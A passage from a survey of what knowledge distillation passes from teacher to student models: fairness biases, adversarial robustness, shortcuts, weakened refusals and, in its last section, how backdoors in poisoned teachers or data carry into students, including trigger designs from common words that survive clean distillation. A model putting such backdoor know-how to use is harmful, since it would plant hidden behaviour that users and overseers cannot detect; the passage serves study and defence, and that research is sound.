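| ImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 → ResNet-56 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | ResNet-56 → ResNet-56 | +2.2 | −1.5 |

In the long-tailed version, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. This imbalance turned a gain for the worst classes into a loss. But rarity alone doesn't predict harm. In a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the worst class gained 4.4 points.

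The harm seems to come from classes where the teacher is confidently wrong. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the long-tailed CIFAR-100 classes into ten bands by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the bands, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher in these bands.

This can happen even when the correct label is part of the loss. Suppose that, for an image from a rare class, the teacher assigns a probability of 20% to that class and 70% to a common one. If the loss gives imitation a weight of 0.8 and the correct label 0.2, the student's combined target is 36% for the rare class and 56% for the common one. Large teachers usually classify their own training images correctly, so such targets may be uncommon in training. But a student that learns to generalize as its teacher does will also repeat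 the teacher's mistakes on new images.

The effect also occurs outside image classification. When Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but it fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Their remedy gives each class its own imitation weight. For class $y$ out of $L$, with teacher probabilities $p$, the weight is

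$$\alpha_y = \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}\Big[p_y - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{y'\neq y} p_{y'}\Big]\Big)$$

where the average is over held-out examples of that class. With 100 classes, a class to which the teacher correctly gives 90% has a weight of 0.90, and one to which it gives 5% has a weight of 0.04, so the student learns the second almost entirely from the correct labels.

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, this method raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%, above the 2.3% reached without distillation. On ImageNet, the ten worst classes regained most of the accuracy they had lost, but on the long-tailed version the worst 100 classes did not improve. The method needs labelled examples that the teacher hasn't trained on. To estimate the weights, Lukasik and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset that wasn't long-tailed and trained an additional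 teacher on the rest.

### What temperature changes

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, studied which classes distillation affects and how the distillation temperature matters. For each setting, they trained five teachers, five distilled students and five non-distilled students. They then tested whether each class's accuracy, relative to the model's overall accuracy, differed between two of these kinds of model.

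With a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students on ImageNet, 77 of the 1,000 classes differed between the distilled and non-distilled students at a temperature of 2, and 314 differed between the distilled student and the teacher. At a temperature of 10, these counts were 408 and 86, respectively. Overall accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.8%. About 50 classes would differ by chance at the significance threshold used, so 77 is weak evidence of a difference, but 408 is far more than chance would produce. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet students, the number of classes that differed from the non-distilled student rose from 5 out of 100, the number expected by chance, to 22.

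A higher distillation temperature makes the student inherit more of the teacher's pattern of strong and weak classes. This trend does not hold at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's labels are nearly uniform.

Whether inheriting the pattern is good depends on the teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured fairness on three datasets, each with its own task and groups: detecting smiles in photographs of young and older celebrities, detecting toxicity in social media posts that do or do not refer to gender or race, and identifying shapes of different colours in artificial images. All figures are percentage points, and the last column uses a temperature of 10 for images and 9 for posts.

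| Task and group | Measure | Teacher | Non-distilled student | Student, $T=1$ | Student, high $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, age | EOD | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| | DPD | 9.4 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Toxic posts, gender | EOD | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| | DPD | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Toxic posts, race | EOD | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| | DPD | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Shapes, colour | EOD | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
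| | DPD | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

Raising the temperature lowered both measures throughout. But the teacher was fairer than the non-distilled student in every row, so the distilled students could improve by becoming more like their teachers. None of these comparisons includes a teacher less fair than the non-distilled student, and such a teacher might well have had the opposite effect.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also stress that a student can end up fairer than its teacher. In the table, the student has a lower DPD than its teacher in all four comparisons, but a lower EOD in only one. DPD is weak evidence here, as the results on the shapes show. The teacher classified every shape correctly, so its DPD of 3.6 reflects how the shapes were distributed among the colours. The student was 93% accurate and got a lower DPD only by making mistakes.

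### DistilBERT and the case that compression helps

The best-known dispute concerns BERT, a language model from Google that predicts missing words, and DistilBERT, a student with the same design but fewer layers (66 million parameters instead of 110 million). Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, retrained DistilBERT on 30% of its original data and measured its bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The test takes the model's internal vectors for short sentences that contain male or female words and compares them with the vectors for two contrasting topics, such as careers and family. For a gendered sentence $w$ and topics $A$ and $B$, the association is

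$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The score is the difference in average $s$ between male and female sentences, divided by the standard deviation. Zero means no association.

The student's bias score averaged 0.99 over six tests. Training without the loss term that matches the teacher's probabilities lowered that score to about 0.7 and lowered the student's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 76.7 to 75.2. Ahn and colleagues conclude that imitation increases gender bias. However, most of the drop in bias came from one test, where the score went from 1.43 to 0.14, and bias increased on two of the six tests. Ahn and colleagues also found more bias in students with fewer layers (a correlation of −0.82).

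Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*. On the same six tests, they measured an average of 0.62 for BERT and 0.14 for the released DistilBERT. The retrained student therefore scores well above BERT, unlike the released one. The reason for this difference is unclear, though the smaller training set may have contributed. Ahn and colleagues report no score for BERT, so their experiment shows which parts of the training increase bias, but not that the student is more biased than its teacher.

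Gonçalves and Strubell also used StereoSet, in which a model completes a sentence by choosing a stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or unrelated option. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotype 50% of the time. The language score is higher when the model avoids the unrelated option.

| StereoSet | Gender | Race | Religion | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 84.2 |
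| DistilBERT | 51.6 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa | 66.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 89.0 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 64.3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 89.2 |

DistilBERT's bias score is close to the unbiased 50%, but its language score fell sharply, and a model that picked at random between the two meaningful options would also score 50%. *DiFair* (2023), using another test, similarly suggests that DistilBERT may appear fairer because it has become worse at predicting words, so it gives "he" and "she" low and therefore similar probabilities. DistilRoBERTa, distilled from a later relative of BERT, is better evidence of what competent students do because it kept its language ability, and it also kept most of its teacher's stereotypes. On another test, CrowS-Pairs, however, its gender score fell from 60.2 to 52.9.

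Bias scores can rise or fall with student size. Among the Pythia language models, which were not distilled, Gonçalves and Strubell found that gender stereotyping rose from 59.8 in the smallest model to 69.0 in the largest. A small student could therefore score lower than its teacher just because it is small. Ahn and colleagues found the opposite relationship between size and bias using SEAT, which measures distances between a model's internal vectors rather than its choice of sentences.

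Whether distillation seems to harm or help fairness can also depend on the baseline. In the smiling task above, the high-temperature student had an EOD of 5.0, slightly worse than its teacher's 4.7 but clearly better than the non-distilled student's 6.1. The comparison with the non-distilled student is the better test of distillation because it holds the student's size fixed. Gonçalves and Strubell compare students only with their teachers, so they measure the combined effect of distillation and a smaller model.

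### Language models trained on synthetic answers

Student language models now often learn from text that their teacher wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such text over-represents majority views and leaves out rarer ones, so a student may exaggerate its teacher's biases. Most direct tests so far train a model on its own output, so the same model is both teacher and student.

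Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had Llama-3.1-8B write deliberately biased biographies. They mixed these with real ones, in shares from 5% to 50%, and fine-tuned the same model on 3,600 examples. At every share, the model became more accurate at guessing men's professions and less accurate at guessing women's. It recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was larger for men. The largest disparities in hiring recommendations came from biographies written with a neutral prompt that neither asked for bias nor balanced the sexes, so a developer could introduce the problem without intending to.

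In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. The model wrote these either by continuing the opening of a real biography or by following three examples. Each round started from the previous round's model in the "continued" runs, and from the same starting point in the "restarted" runs. The bias score is based on the squared difference between how often the model correctly identifies each profession for men and for women.

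| Round | Continued, openings | Continued, examples | Restarted, openings | Restarted, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

After one round, bias had risen in all four settings, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had barely changed. This supports the claim that fairness deteriorates before ordinary measures show a problem. The later rounds are less consistent. In the second column, the bias score returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model's MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-choice questions. As with DistilBERT, a low bias score may only mean that the model has stopped working well. The experiment covers only one small model. The original model's bias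 score was 10.3, so fine-tuning on human text had already increased the bias.

There is less evidence about students of a different, larger model. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on questions designed to elicit stereotypes, and found both high accuracy and elevated bias. The study had no control student, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from R1.

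### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is a fairer teacher. When Ahn and colleagues replaced theirs with a debiased version, the student's SEAT score fell from 0.99 to 0.84, though one of the six tests got worse. Because only the teacher changed, the drop is also fairly direct evidence that students inherit bias. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) warns, based on experiments with language and images, that a student may amplify any bias that debiasing leaves in the teacher.

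Other methods change the student's training data. Ahn and colleagues blended gendered word pairs. Where "he" appears, the student gets a mixture of "he" and "she" as input and a matching mixture of the teacher's outputs as its target. This lowered the SEAT score to 0.74 with no change in the GLUE average. *Mitigating gender bias in distilled language models via counterfactual role reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) added gender-swapped sentences during distillation, which made the student's text depend less on whether a prompt mentioned a man or a woman. Both methods treat gender as binary and require someone to choose the word pairs in advance. *FairDistillation* (2022) instead applies probabilistic rules to the teacher's predictions, which reduced gender stereotypes but slightly lowered performance on some tasks.

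*Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021) assumes that even a biased teacher has learned some useful internal features that do not reveal a person's group, and trains the student to match those. The aim is a student that is fairer than the teacher and more accurate than a model retrained from scratch under fairness constraints. The paper considers only students with the same architecture as the teacher, so the method does not produce a smaller model, which is the usual reason for distilling.

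Developers who receive a finished student may not have its training data. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjust such a student using pairs of good and bad answers, and use a substitute dataset to keep its other behaviour close to the original. In distilled GPT-2 models, the repair improved their measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and worsened text prediction by at most 1.6%. They tested truthfulness and ethics but not differences between groups, so it is unknown whether the repair would reduce group bias.

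## Robustness: does resistance to altered inputs pass?

Robustness is how well a model copes when its inputs change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph that still looks like a car to a person but that the model labels a cat. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each of them within a fixed limit. Inputs can also change without an attacker, which is called distribution shift. For example, a model trained on photographs may have to classify sketches.

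Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A model that resists a weak attack scores high even if a stronger attack would defeat it. The first attempt to get robustness from distillation had this problem.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, trained both at a high temperature, and then used the student at the normal temperature of 1. They wanted small changes in the input to have less effect on the student's output, which should make it harder to attack. The method seemed to work, as the success rate of attacks fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on a network for handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on one for CIFAR-10 photographs.

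The teacher had no special resistance to pass on, so any gain had to come from the distillation itself. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found no gain. During training, the student offsets the temperature $T$ by making its logits about $T$ times larger. A network that would normally give three classes logits of 5, 2 and 0 gives them about 500, 200 and 0 if trained at $T=100$. When the temperature is set back to 1, the second class has a probability of about $10^{-130}$, and a small change to the image makes no noticeable difference to it. Attackers at the time chose which pixels to change by calculating how the network would respond. The huge logits spoiled that calculation but did not remove the network's weak spots.

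Once Carlini and Wagner allowed for the distilled network's larger logits, their attack on it succeeded on 96.4% of images. The same attack succeeded on 86% against an undistilled network, though they had designed it for the distilled one. Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that succeeded against both kinds of network every time.

### Distilling a robust teacher

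A truly robust teacher makes a better test of inheritance. Developers usually produce one by adversarial training, which generates harmful alterations to the images during training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled such teachers into MobileNetV2, a small and fast network. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

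They first used only unaltered images. Their own method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), adds altered ones:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\text{KL}\big(q^{(T)}(x+\delta),\,p^{(T)}(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_y^{(T)}(x)\big)$$

As before, $p$ is the teacher's output and $q$ is the student's. $\delta$ is the alteration within the limit that most reduces the student's probability for the correct label. The student's output for the altered image has to match the teacher's output for the original. In most of the experiments $\alpha$ was 1, which removes the second term. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and its last column shows MobileNetV2 after adversarial training without a teacher.

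| Images and teacher | Teacher | Student, unaltered images | Student, ARD | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 44.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet | 56.6 | 21.7 | 50.4 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100, robust WideResNet | 28.4 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 22.8 |

The student of the ordinary ResNet-18 is a control for the student of the robust one. When both students train only on unaltered images, their robustness differs by 38 points, so the robust teacher's student got its robustness from the teacher. With ARD the difference is less than six points, and most of the student's robustness comes from training on altered images. That makes it less surprising that the student ended up more robust than its teacher.

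Distilling a robust teacher on unaltered images did not reliably produce a robust student. Another WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, but its student reached only 5.5%. The student classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.4% for its teacher, so it had evidently learned cues that the teacher did not use. Training on correct labels had a similar effect. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, giving the labels just 5% of the weight in the loss raised the student's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.9% to 91.6% but cut its robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7%. Correct labels can protect rare classes from a teacher's mistakes, but training on them also rewards any cue that predicts the label, including cues that an attacker can easily change.

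A more robust teacher does not necessarily produce a more robust student. The robust WideResNet in the table beats the robust ResNet-18 by 12 points, yet their ARD students are almost equally robust. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 MobileNetV2 networks in six ways, and all 60 failed on the same 8,979 CIFAR-10 images under attack. For the largest architecture they tried, the number was 1,559.

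A large teacher can be confident about many of these images because it uses features that the student cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorizing irrelevant details of individual images, which an attacker can exploit. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network. They also compared two real teachers, one nearly certain about the hard images (an average entropy of 0.06 nats) and one very unsure (1.88, where an even spread over ten classes would be 2.30). With ARD, the confident teacher's student reached a robust accuracy of 40.07%, and the unsure teacher's student reached 49.62%. Four other distillation methods gave gaps of a similar size. The two teachers differ in many other ways, but the pattern also held across a larger set of public models, where higher teacher entropy on the hard images predicted a more robust student. Teachers that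 were more robust themselves tended to have less robust students.

### Where the student looks and what fools it

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of properties. It compared each distilled student with an independent student with the same architecture but no teacher. One of the three distillation methods matches the teacher's probabilities, and the other two match its internal features.

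The researchers mapped the parts of 5,000 images that most influenced each network's decision. If distillation had no effect, the teacher's map would be closer to the distilled student's than to the independent student's for half the images. With all three distillation methods, it was closer for more than half.

Next they altered images to fool a ResNet-50 teacher and tested the successful ones on ResNet-18 students. These images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. The effect was larger on CIFAR-100, where the rate for one pair of networks rose from 31% to between 49% and 63%. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally, so the distilled students had inherited their teacher's particular weaknesses rather than become more fragile in general.

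Students also learned to ignore changes that their teacher ignored. A teacher trained on randomly recoloured images gave an image and its recoloured copy the same label 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the independent student. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on normally coloured images reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two. The figure was considerably lower with a teacher that had no colour training, so most of the gain came from what the colour-trained teacher had learned.

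Finally, Ojha and colleagues tested students on unfamiliar kinds of images. One test used drawings that show only the edges of objects, which neither the teacher nor the students had trained on. An independent student agreed with the teacher on 12% of these drawings, while some distilled students agreed on at least 30%. In another test, the teacher learned from four collections of photographs and the student from only three of them. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on the fourth from 54.3% to 71.8%.

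Their explanation is that a correct label shows only which side of the teacher's decision boundary an input lies on, whereas the teacher's probabilities also reflect its distance from the boundary. Suppose a teacher scores two-feature inputs with $z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$ and answers "yes" when $z$ is positive. The inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) score −1, 2 and 1. Many linear formulas give the answers no, yes and yes, but only one gives those three scores. A linear student that matches the scores therefore has the teacher's exact boundary and agrees with the teacher even on inputs it has never seen. In general, recovering a linear teacher with $m$ features takes $m+1$ suitable inputs.

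Deep networks follow this only approximately. Ojha and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure the overlap between the regions that two networks assign to each class. On coloured digits, which only the teacher had trained on, the overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for the independent student and 0.67 for one that matched the teacher's probabilities. Architecture matters too. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, images that fooled the teacher were no more likely to fool the distilled student than the independent one.

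Unlike the fairness comparisons in the previous section, the experiment also included a teacher less fair than the independent student. The independent student classified faces by gender about equally well across races. The teacher was more accurate overall but worse for one race. Distillation improved the student's average accuracy but improved its accuracy less for that race, so the student became unfair too.

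### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, such as a hospital's stamp on its X-rays. Image classifiers often use texture as a shortcut, and Ojha and colleagues found that a teacher's reliance on one cue over another can pass to its student. They trained a teacher on images in altered styles, then tested it on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The teacher went by shape in about 81% of its correct decisions, compared with about 21% for an independent student. With two of the three distillation methods, students distilled on ordinary photographs relied more on shape than the independent student did.

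A student can also pick up a shortcut that its teacher does not use. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled large image classifiers into small ones that distinguish five wading birds. They put a handwritten digit in a corner of each training image, with a different digit for each species, and then tested the students on images with random digits. The teachers ignored the digits and were right 97% to almost 100% of the time. Students trained to match only the teachers' outputs were right 24% to 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

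The linear example shows how this can happen. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training input, the teacher's scores show only that the two weights add up to 5. A student that puts all 5 on $x_2$ matches the teacher in training but fails when the features differ. Matching internal layers gives the student more information about the teacher. The best such method kept accuracy between 58% and 86%, and above 90% when only half the images had digits.

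Small models may be more prone to shortcuts, whether or not they are distilled. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, studied networks that identify web services from encrypted traffic, and planted a feature that gave away the right answer in 90% of training examples. When the feature pointed to a wrong answer, the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.10 for the teacher, 0.19 for a non-distilled student and 0.20 for a distilled one. Nearly all of the distilled student's extra reliance on the feature therefore came from its smaller size. Some students never received the feature, but their calibration error was still 0.9 percentage points higher if their teacher had relied on it, with no change in accuracy. Distillation also gave no protection from distribution shift. As traffic changed over 35 weeks,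 every student's score fell from about 0.90 to 0.69.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* reaches a similar conclusion. It measures how much worse models do on test questions where shortcuts fail. On average, distilled students differed from their teachers on this measure by 12.7 points, but from non-distilled students by only 2.2. Larger teachers did not reliably help. Training data chosen to weaken the shortcuts helped most, reducing the gap between student and teacher from 12.7 points to 8.2. Distilling in several steps through models of intermediate size reduced it to 9.9. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) instead uses an early version of the teacher as a negative example to steer the student away from features that the teacher relied on at first and later dropped.

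### Whether refusals survive

For a language model, the closest equivalent of an adversarial example is a harmful request that someone has reworded or translated so that the model answers instead of refusing. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that distilling a model that refuses reliably can make students refuse less reliably. They fine-tuned three students on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of requests. After fine-tuning, the students' rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B. Repeated runs confirmed the first two increases but not the third.

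About a third of o1-mini's responses were borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject, rather than plain refusals. Removing these reduced the damage, and two of the students became safer than before. The students had also lost 5 to 8 points on a school mathematics test, which suggests that fine-tuning had made them forget some of their earlier training, including their training to refuse. Without a control student, it is unclear how much of the harm was specific to o1-mini's answers. Zhang and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which training on a teacher's logits weakened safety about 50% more than training on its written answers.

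Training a student only on harmless answers can make it less safe than its teacher. In Jahan and Sun's *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student trained only on a medical model's harmless answers gave unsafe replies to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for its base model. The student may have inherited some of this increase, since the teacher was also less safe than the base model, but the student's rate was still 20 percentage points above the teacher's. A developer could easily miss such a change because, as König and colleagues point out, evaluations of distilled models focus on whether the student kept the teacher's skill at the task.

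Newer methods try to keep refusals by changing who writes the training text. *ThinkSafe* (2026) argues that a larger teacher's safe answers may be too unlike what the student would write. It instead tells the student that a request is harmful, has it write a refusal, and trains it on the refusals it produces. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned the safer behaviour without inheriting the excessive refusals.

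*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) applies an idea much like ARD's to language models. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student, receives the harmful request unaltered, sometimes with an instruction to refuse. The student receives an altered version and learns to match the teacher's probabilities as it writes its own response. For harmless requests, both receive the same text, which discourages the student from refusing those too.

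## Backdoors: distilling a poisoned teacher

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker deliberately trains into a model, unlike the unintended weaknesses in the previous section. It appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph or a rare string of letters in a prompt. Developers often download teacher models from public platforms, so a student might inherit a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about.

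The attacker trains the model on two tasks at once. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, write the loss for a teacher $T$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{L(T(x),\,y)}_{\text{normal task}} + \underbrace{L(T(x+\delta),\,t)}_{\text{backdoor}}\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$, $\delta$ is the trigger and $t$ is the attacker's target answer.

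The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the target, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger for which it does the same. Ordinary mistakes can look like a weak backdoor. If a ten-class network with no backdoor misclassifies 25% of photographs and spreads its mistakes evenly, it assigns nearly 3% of them to any particular wrong class.

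### Why an ordinary backdoor should disappear

The linear teacher from the previous section shows why. Add a feature $x_3$ that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and give it a large weight:

$$z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 1 + 50x_3$$

On clean inputs the last term is zero, so the student can match every score whatever its own weight on $x_3$. Training doesn't change that weight, because its gradient is proportional to $x_3$. A student whose weight starts near zero therefore keeps it there and ignores the trigger. The argument fails if ordinary inputs contain something like the trigger, if the training data aren't clean, or if the student starts from the teacher's weights, which already include the 50.

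Experiments mostly support this. Hong and colleagues tested ten image backdoors, each of which worked on at least 94% of triggered photographs in the teacher. In students distilled on 10,000 clean photographs, the backdoors worked on 5.5% of triggered photographs on average and 17.8% at most.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that make Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Success rates in the teachers ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%, but no student exceeded 5.7%, and none was more than three percentage points above its own false trigger rate. The trigger words occurred in about 1% of the instructions. But most of these backdoors were weak to begin with, since five of the six teachers responded to their trigger less than 37%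 of the time.

### Triggers that overlap with ordinary inputs

*INK* (2023) takes its backdoor trigger from natural image features, which clean photographs also contain to some degree. It reports that this backdoor worked at least as well in students as in their teacher, while four ordinary backdoors mostly failed. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) likewise states that a backdoor passes through clean data only if the trigger occurs there naturally.

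De Muri and colleagues got a similar result in text with a trigger made of several common words that rarely occur together. A single trigger word slightly raises the teacher's probability of the target behaviour without setting off the backdoor, and that rise shows up in the soft labels whenever the word appears. When the researchers removed every instruction containing any of the words and then gradually restored those instructions, transfer increased with the number restored.

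The table gives their results for two target behaviours, answering in French and answering harmful requests, in percent.

| Behaviour | Teacher → student | Teacher, trigger | Student, trigger | Student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | 82.9 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| French | Llama 2 → Llama 2 | 89.8 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| French | Llama 2 → Mistral | 89.8 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Harmful | Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | 98.4 | 63.3 | 45.3 |
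| Harmful | Llama 2 → Llama 2 | 96.3 | 25.3 | 5.1 |
| Harmful | Llama 2 → Mistral | 98.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 |

The French backdoor clearly passed to the student in all three pairs, including to Mistral, which comes from a different developer, so the transfer does not require shared weights. The result for the harmful backdoor is less clear, because the Mistral student answered harmful requests as often without the trigger as with it. It had become less safe in general but had not acquired the backdoor.

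Whether a backdoor transfers also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a similar trigger to make teachers refuse requests, then distilled them into students on 3,000 ordinary questions. A Gemma-4B student trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, while one trained on the teacher's written answers refused 1.5%, the same as before distillation. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 69% and 3%.

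A student can estimate the teacher's probabilities from written answers, but it needs many samples to estimate rare events. Suppose one of the trigger words appears in 300 questions and raises the chance of a refusal from almost zero to 0.5%. The soft labels reflect this increase in all 300 questions, but the written answers contain only one or two refusals.

Some of these results don't fit the linear argument. When the trigger was a made-up word that ordinary questions would not contain, the Gemma-4B student trained to match the teacher's probabilities still refused 41.5% of triggered prompts. Even on lists of numbers, one numeric trigger reached 35%. These students started from the same base model as their teacher, which may have helped the backdoor transfer. Smaller students with a different base model inherited less, but their size could also explain that. Most of the results come from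 a single training run.

### Synthetic and poisoned training data

Developers who cannot get the teacher's training data, often for privacy reasons, may use data-free distillation, which trains the student on synthetic or unrelated images. One common approach trains an image generator $P$ to find inputs on which teacher $T$ and student $S$ disagree:

$$\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\big]$$

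The student has the most to learn from these inputs. But if the teacher has a backdoor and the student does not, they disagree strongly on triggered images, so the generator may produce something close to the trigger. In the linear example, nothing keeps $x_3$ at zero. The table shows Hong and colleagues' success rates for six triggers, in percent. The last column shows the rates with their defence, described below.

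| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, generated images | Generated images, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in corner | 99.9 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 0.7 |
| Watermark | 100 | 11.1 | 93.9 | 22.5 |
| 3×3 square | 98.7 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 33.3 |
| Blended pattern | 99.7 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 23.1 |
| 8×8 square | 99.6 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 9.3 |
| Square in corner | 97.8 | 9.1 | 37.8 | 1.9 |

Four other triggers, including several that spread over the whole image, succeeded at most 17.5% of the time with generated images. When Hong and colleagues replaced the generated images with patches of one large photograph, the grid and the watermark succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, so a backdoor can transfer without a generator, through the teacher's soft labels for unfamiliar images alone. The teacher's architecture also matters, since the grid succeeded only 4.6% of the time with generated images and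 a deeper teacher.

A student can learn a backdoor from poisoned training data even when its teacher has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added images containing a trigger that a clean teacher already assigned to the attacker's target class. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class.

When both the teacher and the data are poisoned, it is hard to tell which gave the student its backdoor. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) separates the two using reference students that learn from the poisoned data without the teacher's contribution. The Llama and Gemma reference students acquired the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students did. The Qwen student, which was the smallest, needed the teacher to acquire it.

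On-policy distillation can pass on a backdoor too. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), Luo, Qi and colleagues used a teacher that was safe except for its backdoor. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the success rate in the student reached up to 70%, and more passes through the data raised it further. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) traces this to the teacher's scores. If the student gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, and the teacher gives it $q_C(v)$ without the trigger and $q_T(v)$ with it, the trigger changes the reverse KL loss by

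$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{q_C(v)}{q_T(v)}$$

The student's $\log p(v)$ terms cancel, leaving only the trigger's effect on the teacher. Removing that effect from the teacher's probabilities reduced the triggered behaviour in the student.

### Backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher

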